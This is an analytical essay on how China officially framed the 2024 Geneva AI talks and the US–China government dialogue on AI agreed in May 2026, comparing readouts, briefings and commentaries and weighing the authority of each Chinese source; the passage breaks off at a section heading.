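# China's official account of the US–China government dialogue on AI

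## Who speaks for China, and the earlier talks on AI

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry announced this on 19 May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the state news agency's English report, is two sentences long. The Chinese announcement did not describe the dialogue's scope or content, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. American officials supplied most of the detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "AI protocols" and of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. China's own texts are the place to check whether Beijing accepted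 the American description of the dialogue's purpose.

### How much weight a Chinese text carries

After a meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and can leave out whatever it likes. Chinese texts are also hard to interpret because some carry more official authority than others.

Xi's own words carry the most authority. Versions in China's own media, in Chinese or in official translation, count as authoritative because officials have vetted them; the same words in the foreign press need more caution. The Foreign Ministry's readouts of Xi's meetings with other heads of state also belong in the most authoritative category. They are usually impersonal. When the Chinese readout of Xi's November 2024 meeting with Joe Biden used "I" for some of Xi's thoughts, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found it unusual enough to wonder whether the drafters had copied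 from Xi's speech.

The Foreign Ministry has its own ranking of statements. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one in the name of the ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's statement, and an answer at the daily press briefing ranks lowest. Such answers are rarely improvised. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) opens with a Xinhua reporter asking about a visit by Vladimir Putin that China had just announced, and Wang replies with the dates and topics. The question lets the ministry put a prepared text on record. The announcement of 19 May 2026 also took this form, with spokesperson Guo Jiakun answering "a related query".

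Xinhua mostly relays what officials say. Its reports are good evidence of a spokesperson's words, but its commentaries do not represent the state's position unless Xinhua marks them as authorized. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, can speak for the party's Central Committee, and does so in its editorials and in articles labeled as the work of its "commentator". Other signed commentaries rank lower, including those by Zhong Sheng, the pen name the paper uses for commentary on foreign affairs. A Zhong Sheng piece carries more weight than a professor's op-ed because the party's own paper chose to print it, but much less than a government position. Ambassadors speak for the government, but they address foreign audiences and their statements have no fixed rank, so they can be friendlier or blunter than a briefing text.

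Analysts worked out these ranks largely from crises, such as China's border wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, when China issued higher-ranking statements as fighting drew near. The ranking is less precise for a dialogue on AI. It helps readers judge how much emphasis the leadership put on a text, but not whether the text is complete. The statement of 19 May had the lowest rank, yet it reported a decision by two presidents. Some scholars doubt that this kind of reading is still worthwhile now that other sources on China are so plentiful. Miller, a specialist in Chinese official media, responds in the *China Leadership Monitor* that the premises behind the old method "still hold".

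Scholars at state universities and think tanks regularly go beyond anything officials have published, and sometimes criticize the government, although foreign readers easily take them for its mouthpieces because the state employs them. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, did both in an August 2026 essay, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao 2026). Xiao complained, as no spokesperson would, that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the renewed dialogue, and so had left the United States to shape much of the story. Such views are evidence of which ideas are circulating in Beijing, and some may reach officials, but they do not commit the government to anything.

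Nearly every Chinese text on AI refers to US export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of specific goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. The rules at issue here are mainly those on advanced AI chips. American officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a narrow set of technologies, and Chinese officials repeat the phrase as a criticism.

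### Geneva, May 2024

The US and China had held talks on AI before the 2026 dialogue. Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts should talk about the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives the agenda that the Foreign Ministry announced beforehand, "as agreed by the two sides". It covered the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", which left each side free to raise whatever it wanted.

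According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included representatives of the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese readout first appeared on the WeChat account of Yang's department, a low-profile outlet. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the readout in full, found "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

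The Chinese government's website soon followed with an official English version, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm. The two governments' accounts of the same day compare as follows.

| | White House | CGTN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
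| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance, and AI for economic and social development |
| Global rules | Consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI; no mention of the United Nations | The United Nations as "main channel" |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
| Next | Open lines of communication on risk, as part of managing competition | Carrying out the presidents' San Francisco consensus |

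Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. Both accounts can be accurate, since each covers only part of the same meeting, so a subject's absence from one readout is poor evidence that it did not come up. The accounts also differed in emphasis. The Americans mentioned the benefits of AI for developing countries and the Chinese mentioned risk, but the Americans treated safety as the purpose of the meeting, while the Chinese treated it as one item alongside development, the UN and the lifting of restrictions. A similar split reappeared in May 2026, when Bessent talked about models in the wrong hands and Guo talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

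The English versions differ in wording, so individual words should be read with some caution. CGTN has "solemn position" and "repression", while Geopolitechs has "stern stance" and "pressure". SecurityWeek's news report, *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites 'Misuse' of AI by China*, also has "pressure". The official English describes the UN's role as the "main channel", but the translation has "a leading role", which is a weaker claim. The target of the complaint is clearer, and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore institute, identified it as the Commerce Department's export controls.

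Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that nothing came of the Geneva talks because the two sides wanted to discuss different things: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer adds that Washington rejected any trade of "chips for safety" in 2024 and should do so again. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, called the talks "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Hass blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which let each side arrive with its own idea of the agenda.

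Both accounts are American, and the published record only partly supports them. The open-ended third agenda item fits Hass's complaint well. The list of agencies fits Singer's account less well, because China's technical ministries took part and the two officials who led the American side held policy posts. RSIS observed at the time that both governments had set a low standard for success and expected no tangible result.

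### The UN resolutions and the nuclear statement

The two governments cooperated more successfully at the United Nations that year. Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), written for the UN's news service, reports that on 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. Neither resolution is binding, and both concern civilian AI.

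Each country's resolution has the same emphasis as its position in Geneva. The American resolution focuses on safety, personal data and human rights, and the Chinese one on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, including by transferring technology. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). Fu then criticized a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The resolution that the United States had just supported calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu argued that American actions did not foster an inclusive one. Co-sponsoring the resolution had required little of the United States, but it gave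 China agreed wording to cite when criticizing American policy.

The most substantial result of the period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout's sentence on this does not mention AI, but it appears in the paragraph about AI. The United States had made the commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, an American official had publicly urged China to match it.

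In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He said nobody was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons, and the worry was that, over the long term, two nuclear powers would be unable to agree on anything in this field. Asked whether China had changed its position after declining to join an earlier text on AI and nuclear launches in Seoul, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was. He had no assurance that Trump's incoming team would build on it.

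The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons and provides no means of checking compliance. It leaves open what AI may do elsewhere in a nuclear force, for example in early warning. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same Tsinghua center as Xiao, calls it a "clear red line" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and wants both sides to break those systems down step by step to find where the risks are.

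Lima is also a good test of the ranking of Chinese texts, because the Foreign Ministry published two accounts within four hours. The leaders' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence and the co-sponsored resolutions. It lacks two clauses of the American readout, one on addressing the risks of AI systems and improving safety, the other on prudence in military AI. Both clauses are in the spokesperson's later and lower-ranking account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Anyone who compared only the senior text with the White House's would have wrongly concluded that China had balked at the language on safety.

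Whether the Geneva dialogue led to the nuclear agreement in Lima is uncertain. The newsletter on Chinese AI safety credits the dialogue with producing the agreement, while Singer sees no meaningful progress from it. The White House described the Lima language as "building on" the dialogue, but neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, so a link is only plausible.

### Two years without official talks

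The two governments held no further official AI talks for two years after the Geneva meeting, which is hard to reconcile with Sun's description of the meeting as making AI "a standing item" in their dialogue. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. According to Sun, both sides said after Xi and Trump met in Busan in 2025 that they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation in AI, but this led to no meeting of officials before the Beijing summit.

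China kept holding AI talks with other governments. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an official dialogue with Britain in Beijing on 20 May 2025, which included several of the Chinese agencies that had been in Geneva. The head of the ministry's arms control department chaired the Chinese side, whereas for the talks with the Americans the ministry had sent the head of the regional desk that manages relations with Washington. This difference lends some support to Singer's view that China treated the Geneva talks as being about the relationship as much as the technology.

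Chinese and American scholars and former officials, who have no authority to negotiate, have also met in unofficial talks known as Track 2 dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua have run one on AI and international security since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Its participants have published three reports on terminology, because equivalent English and Chinese terms can mean different things to each side. Other Track 2 groups have worked on loss of control over AI systems and on AI-enabled cyber and biological threats.

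David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in these meetings for Brookings, says in the podcast with Hass that they let people try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". He also acknowledges that Track 2 can never claim more access than official talks and can only hope to bring better ideas. On the Chinese side, Xiao wrote an essay just before Trump arrived in Beijing, proposing expert exchanges on frontier risks, joint discussion of safety testing, and stronger channels for communicating about major AI incidents.

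## The Beijing summit and the statement of 19 May 2026

### Signals before the summit

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, gave the clearest official hint of what Beijing wanted from talks on AI. *Newsweek* interviewed him on 5 May and published *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and ‘Chinamaxxing’* (O'Connor, 2026) on 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began. The magazine asked Xie whether he foresaw cooperation, competition or confrontation in AI. He began by recalling that he had seven long conversations with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, after taking up his post in 2023, and that they discussed AI every time. Xie credited Kissinger with starting a Track 2 dialogue on AI, and said that the technology had brought "unprecedented risks and challenges".

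He also talked about safety in terms that Chinese diplomats had rarely used with an American audience in mind. He said the two countries should engage in a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before ...". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* took these phrases as a sign that Beijing would discuss a wider range of safety issues than the Americans were proposing. That reading seems fair, although the phrase about brakes is vague enough to fit almost any agenda.

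The rest of Xie's answer was about rivalry. *Envoy*, Zhao's (2026) report for the state-run *China Daily*, quotes him as warning against an "Iron Curtain" in AI, meaning a division of the world into closed technological blocs, and against "a Star Wars-style rivalry". He hoped that AI would become a "new frontier" where the two countries worked together to benefit humanity. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that competition should be more like a track race than a boxing match, and that nobody should seek an unfair advantage over competitors by "tying their hands". He was talking about trade, but the complaint applies equally to export controls on chips. Xie thus offered cooperation on safety while objecting to restrictions, much as the Chinese side had in Geneva in 2024.

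In the interview, Xie said that the two governments had already held "two rounds" of dialogue on AI. This is probably wrong, since the public record shows only the Geneva meeting. The governments agreed to a second round, according to the title of an earlier Geopolitechs article, but it never took place. Xie may have counted it anyway, or *Newsweek* may have introduced the error when it edited the conversation for length. Beijing evidently did not object to the interview as a whole, since CGTN (2026) and *China Daily* reported on it the next day.

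The newsletter on Chinese AI safety lists several other people close to the government who had argued for talks since the winter. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Just before the summit, *People's Daily* described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and grouped them with climate change as a challenge for both countries.

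The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. Despite this friction, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the summit might do more than reopen a channel. Their paper, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), discusses whether the presidents could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

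### Five days of briefings

Xi and Trump held talks on 14 May. The ministry's written account of the day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. President Donald Trump’s Visit to China* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), also mentions a welcome ceremony, a banquet and a visit to the Temple of Heaven. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took questions that afternoon on the Middle East, beef, Taiwan and the new formula for the US–China relationship. According to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), nobody asked about AI and Guo did not bring it up.

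The next day, a reporter from TV Asahi, a Japanese broadcaster, asked whether the presidents' talks had produced any outcome on AI cooperation and how the two countries planned to carry it out. Guo replied only that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", without mentioning the United States or a dialogue (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). When *The New York Times* asked whether the leaders had discussed export controls on American chips, Guo did not answer the question and said that China had made its "principled position" clear many times.

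The American side also left unclear whether chip controls were discussed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that".

On Monday 18 May, CCTV, the state broadcaster, asked for China's view of a White House fact sheet on the results of the trip. In a fairly long reply, Guo said the presidents had mapped out dialogue and cooperation in diplomacy, trade, military contacts, law enforcement and "other fields". AI could only have been among the "other fields" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, 2026).

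The announcement came on 19 May, again in reply to a question from CCTV, the state broadcaster. Its reporter said that the two sides had "reportedly" discussed AI regulation and agreed on dialogue and cooperation, and asked for a comment. TV Asahi had asked nearly the same question four days earlier and received a slogan, so Guo was very likely delivering a prepared text to CCTV. The ministry has not explained the delay. It may have needed time to clear the wording, or preferred to wait until the Americans had published their own list of results.

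### What Guo said

Guo's answer is two sentences long. In the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the first sentence describes what China and the United States ought to do about AI, and the second reports what their presidents decided. Xinhua's English report, which appeared about two hours before the transcript, put the decision first. CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) has different wording again, so the state media clearly did not work from a single agreed translation. The wording also differs in an AFP report in The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, and in the Geopolitechs newsletter's summary, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

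| English version | What the presidents agreed to do | What AI should serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "launch government-to-government dialogue" | "social progress and the common welfare" |
| Xinhua | "hold dialogue between the two governments" | "the progress of human civilization and common welfare" |
| CGTN | "launch" in the headline, "hold" in the text | "human progress and the common good" |
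| The Star | "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" | "the progress of human civilisation and the common well-being" |
| Geopolitechs | "launch a government-to-government dialogue" | "the progress of human civilization and the common well-being" |

Guo's answer opens by calling the two countries "two leading AI powers", which puts them on the same level. American officials did so only in part. Bessent called them "the two AI superpowers" but said that China was "substantially behind", and Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot". Fudan University's researchers dispute the size of that lead. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which in March 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a public ranking of models. The same passage reports that private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States. Guo's phrase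 does not depend on these measurements. It presents China as a co-author of whatever the dialogue produces, which matters if the United States expects to set the rules.

Under the 19 May statement, the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". Chinese texts on AI usually name development first, as this one does, and the line Guo gave on 15 May had not mentioned governance. The statement does not mention safety or risk, although Xie had raised both a week earlier. The contrast between CCTV's question about "regulation" and Guo's answer about "governance", a softer word, may exist only in the ministry's English, because Geopolitechs has "governance" in the question as well.

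**Progress and common welfare.** The versions differ most on what AI should serve. Three of the five use "civilization", so the ministry's own "social progress" is probably the looser translation. The difference has little practical importance. In every version the beneficiary is the whole international community, which fits China's argument that two countries should not write the rules for everybody else. Guo did not make that argument. He mentioned neither the United Nations, which China had called the "main channel" in 2024, nor American restrictions, which China had complained about in the same 2024 text. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the UN came up again in September, when a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally.

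**"Constructive exchanges"** is a standard diplomatic compliment. It indicates that the conversation went reasonably well but doesn't describe its content. After Geneva, the Americans had paired "constructive" with "candid", a word diplomats use when there has been open disagreement. Guo used "constructive" alone. But he was summarizing a few minutes of a long summit in half a sentence, so the absence of "candid" is weak evidence that the presidents agreed on much.

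The statement's last clause reports the decision, and its verb affects how much of the 2024 arrangement carries over. A resumed dialogue would have a precedent for its agenda and delegations, while a newly launched one would have to settle both. The ministry chose "launch", but many Chinese scholars wrote as though the old dialogue was starting again. Fudan University quotes Guo's "launch" but itself calls the talks a "resumption" of a mechanism that had been at a standstill. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast note from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), says the presidents agreed to "resume" the dialogue. The June report by Xiao and colleagues at the same center uses "launch", repeating Guo's formula almost word for word. The Chinese text of Xiao's later essay uses both "launch" (启动) and "restart" (重启) for the same talks.

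This inconsistency suggests that the scholars did not see a policy difference between the words, though officials may have. "Launch" lets Trump present the dialogue as his own and lets both governments avoid discussing why the talks under Biden lapsed. But no official gave this as the reason, and Xinhua's "hold" is neutral between the two words.

### What the statement left out

Guo did not say when or where the first meeting would be held, whether ministers, vice ministers or technical experts would attend, or which agency would lead for China. The choice of agency would have suggested how Beijing saw the talks. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry had put its North America department in charge, and Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, as it had once used talks on climate. A delegation led by the science ministry or the internet regulator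 would have pointed to a more technical exchange.

The ministry also published no agenda in May 2026, whereas before Geneva it had published three headings for discussion. It did not name any risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems or military use. Nor did it mention the nuclear statement that Xi had made with Biden in Lima.

Both presidents committed only to having their governments talk, and the White House had not put even that in writing. Geopolitechs noted on the day of Guo's answer that Washington had not formally announced the dialogue, and Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only in television interviews. Guo's answer at a daily briefing was therefore the most formal public record that either government had produced.

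### The American account

Bessent told CNBC on 14 May, during the summit, that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He worried that criminals or terrorists would use the most powerful models for attacks. The immediate background was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic had withheld it from the public for fear that hackers would exploit it, and banks were hurrying to fix the weaknesses.

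Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). After the summit, he ranked the "AI protocols" among its three most important achievements, with the agreements on trade and investment. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or between 12 June and 10 July if counted from the end of the visit.

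Beijing never confirmed this timetable, and the talks took place more than two months late. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the first Chinese report that the talks had taken place, is dated 21 September.

Trump was much less definite than his Treasury secretary. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked about an agreement on guardrails, Trump replied that he and Xi had "talked about it". Pressed on whether anything would come of it, he said, "That could be". He said it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor, but then said that he did want some. He spent most of his answer saying that the United States was far ahead and that Xi had been surprised to learn it. The Chinese texts don't mention Xi being surprised, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to have published that even if it were true.

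Guo's answer confirmed only one of Bessent's remarks, that the two governments would talk, though AFP wrote that it confirmed his remarks. Guo did not mention a protocol, non-state actors, best practices or a starting date, and Bessent did not mention development or the welfare of the international community.

Fudan University's researchers offered the most detailed Chinese criticism of Bessent's account. They argued that he treated American leadership as the condition for having a dialogue, and that he directed the protocol at non-state actors, which avoided any limit on what the two states do themselves. They also argued that he wanted to export American norms. Reuters had quoted him as saying that the United States would build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

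The second point seems to me the strongest, because it follows directly from what Bessent said. A protocol against terrorists and criminals would not restrict either country's army or intelligence services. The third is less well supported, because the quoted words are about AI models and the researchers connected them with the dialogue themselves. They also wrote that Washington had publicly recognized China as an equal competitor "for the first time", which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's "substantially behind".

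They did not criticize the goal itself, and the same article accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping terrorists and criminal networks from using AI to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons.

### "Constructive strategic stability"

The AI dialogue was one result of the summit, but for Beijing the main political result was a new description of the whole relationship. Guo announced on 14 May that both sides had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". He said the formula would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", roughly the rest of Trump's term.

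In arms control, "strategic stability" traditionally means a balance in which neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. In the Chinese formula, the term has a much broader meaning. Guo defined it in four parts: positive stability, with cooperation as "the mainstay" of the relationship; healthy stability, with competition only "within proper limits"; constant stability, with manageable differences; and lasting stability, with peace that each country can count on.

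The definition includes competition between the two countries, which Chinese officials were long reluctant to acknowledge when Americans described the relationship that way. But it makes cooperation the main element and sets limits on competition. It does not specify those limits, and the argument over AI is likely to be about where they lie. An American official could regard export controls on advanced chips as ordinary competition, while Xie's remarks about tying competitors' hands suggest that Chinese officials would place them outside the limits.

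Washington accepted the general idea. *Post U.S.-China Summit* (Weisel 2026), a commentary by a former American trade negotiator now at the Carnegie Endowment, welcomed the commitment to a "constructive, strategically stable relationship". It also described how differently the two governments presented the economic results. For example, the American fact sheet did not mention tariff cuts, while the Chinese account called the outcomes preliminary. The phrase may well have meant different things to the two sides from the start.

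The wording appears to have been ready before the presidents met. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published an essay on 13 May that named AI as an area in which the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability". Guo explained the phrase to reporters the next day. If the essay's date is right, Chinese experts were already applying the phrase to AI while Trump was on his way to Beijing. Guo's statement of 19 May did not connect the dialogue to the phrase, and he did not call the dialogue "integral" to the new vision until September.

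Placing the dialogue under this formula exposes the AI talks to disputes over other issues. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, called the formula the summit's central political outcome. *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* (Jia, 2026) reports that he thought its survival would depend on how it was carried out, above all on Taiwan, where the United States would have to stop selling arms to the island and make clear that it opposes independence. If officials in Beijing agree with Wu, an arms sale could halt the AI dialogue even when the talks themselves were going well. But a dialogue that both presidents count as part of a stable relationship is also more awkward to cancel.

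### How Chinese scholars wanted to fill the agenda

Chinese experts published proposals in the days around the summit. None was government policy, but they give an idea of what officials could have been hearing.

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian warned that both countries could miss one of the few areas left for cooperation if they discussed AI only as a contest. She considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred a short agenda of narrow work, including scenario exercises, on risks the two countries plainly share. She was also concerned that a malfunctioning AI system in one country could look like a deliberate attack to the other.

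*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), by her colleague Sun Chenghao, treats the Geneva meeting as a foundation. Sun proposed extending the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and working out more detailed rules under it. He also listed many civilian topics for cooperation, including AI agents that escape control, deepfakes, employment, public health and climate change. He told AFP that the new talks might be broader than those of 2024, and that the two governments could exchange views on youth employment.

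Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan center whose researchers criticized Bessent, set conditions for the dialogue. Her list of topics was compatible with the American one: cyberattacks, fraud, the protection of critical infrastructure, loss of control, and early warning of incidents. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment or technology-review systems that the United States alone had defined. She warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers. She also did not want the dialogue to become a club of technological powers that left out developing countries. CICIR was more comfortable with a leading role for the two countries, arguing in its essay that only China and the United States could bring the rest of the world to an effective framework.

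The proposals differ most over chips. Sun thought keeping export controls in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere". Fudan's researchers called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in any dialogue on AI. They were thinking of Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 to each of about ten Chinese companies, on condition that the US government received a share of the revenue and that the chips passed through the United States for testing. At the time of writing, Nvidia had delivered none.

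Sun's advice looks better for getting talks started, since the Geneva meeting showed how easily the chip dispute could crowd out everything else. One advantage of the Fudan view is that anyone can check whether chips are being sold, while progress on "governance" is hard to observe. Guo's statement is compatible with either view.

### Two readings of the vagueness

The statement of 19 May may have been vague because there was little to report. The presidents had agreed that their officials should talk, and had left the rest for later. This explanation fits with the absence of a formal American announcement and with Trump's interview on Fox News, in which he would not commit himself even to the existence of guardrails. Fudan's researchers, who had good reason to emphasise the summit's achievements, acknowledged that AI "did not emerge as a separate major agenda item". Weisel, writing at the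 end of May, welcomed the talks but thought material results unlikely in the near term.

Alternatively, Beijing may have kept the statement vague deliberately to avoid committing to an American agenda it considered too narrow. By 19 May, Bessent's description had been public for five days. Guo could have endorsed a protocol against non-state actors with no obvious downside, since Chinese experts agreed that the danger was real. Instead, he chose language that covers the whole field of AI, puts development first and names the international community as the beneficiary. Cai's objection to frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US" suggests a motive, and Xie had already pointed toward broader talks in his interview.

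Guo's language was not new, which weakens the second reading. China had put development alongside risk in Geneva, two years before Bessent said anything about protocols, and "for good and for all" was a stock phrase. Guo may therefore have been repeating familiar wording rather than answering Bessent.

Guo was also vague about nearly everything that week. On 15 May *The New York Times* asked about Trump's claim that China had agreed to buy 200 Boeing jets. Guo talked about mutual benefit but did not confirm the purchase. Weisel's account of the summit treats it as agreed, provided that the United States supplies enough engines and spare parts. Three days later CCTV asked Guo to confirm the White House's claim that both presidents shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea, and he replied that China's policy had not changed. He therefore gave much the same kind of answer to a claim that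 was substantially true and to one that Beijing perhaps did not want to endorse. His failure to repeat Bessent's description of the AI talks could fit either case.

The first reading therefore has better support, at least for May. It assumes only that the Foreign Ministry followed its usual habits and that the two presidents had not gone into detail. Its weakness is that Fudan's researchers report that the two countries' economic teams had been discussing AI before the summit, so Bessent may have been describing something those teams had worked on. The two readings could also both be true. If the agreement had no content yet, Beijing had a good reason to avoid Bessent's terms, because repeating them would have settled the agenda before any negotiation. Evidence of a refusal would be a Chinese official rejecting the limit to non-state actors, or an American official reporting that Beijing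 had turned it down. The ministry's briefings from 14 to 19 May contain no such rejection, and neither Trump nor Bessent reported one in their interviews.

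## The People's Daily commentary of 1 June 2026

Thirteen days after Guo's two-sentence answer, *People's Daily* printed a longer account of what China wanted from working with the United States on AI. The six-paragraph commentary, signed Zhong Sheng, appeared on page 3 of the 1 June issue. Tian (2026) called it one of Beijing's "clearest articulations yet" of where AI fits into the relationship, in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, a report for Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. Most of the commentary is friendly, but its fifth paragraph revives the complaint about American restrictions that Guo had left out. Analysts who read it that week disagreed about whether Beijing was setting terms for the talks.

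### What the pen name signals

Zhong Sheng (钟声), the newspaper's own pen name, means "sound of a bell" and is also a pun on "voice of China". Party bodies use many such pen names. *The Repetition Complex* (2025), by the research group China Media Project, explains that they let powerful departments state official positions while signaling their authority to other insiders. For example, writers from the party's propaganda department and its financial commission use the name Zhong Caiwen. The group's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) nicknamed the Zhong Sheng persona "Mr. Miffed".

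Opinions differ on how much authority the name Zhong Sheng carries. China Policy's *tolling of the bell*, a consultancy's glossary entry, treats a Zhong Sheng article as the view of the party's center, approved "at all levels". A note under the commentary's English version, People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), says only that the newspaper often uses the name to express its views on foreign affairs. Both descriptions could be right if senior people clear the articles but the government does not have to stand by them. A speaker at a seminar of the Institute of Chinese Studies (2025) in New Delhi argued that the commentaries serve as diplomatic tools and warnings while keeping China's position ambiguous. In June 2026, that ambiguity let the newspaper attack chip controls without making a demand that Chinese negotiators would have to defend.

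Zhong Sheng commentaries are often critical, but the editors placed this one among good news. Manoj Kewalramani, an Indian scholar who writes a newsletter on the paper, translated the whole commentary in Tracking People's Daily's *Zhong Sheng*. He had predicted warmer coverage of the United States after Trump's visit and counted three positive items on the page, including the commentary. The other two covered a pickleball evening for American teenagers at China's embassy in Washington and a centenary dinner in New York where prominent Americans called for more exchanges.

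### The case for cooperation

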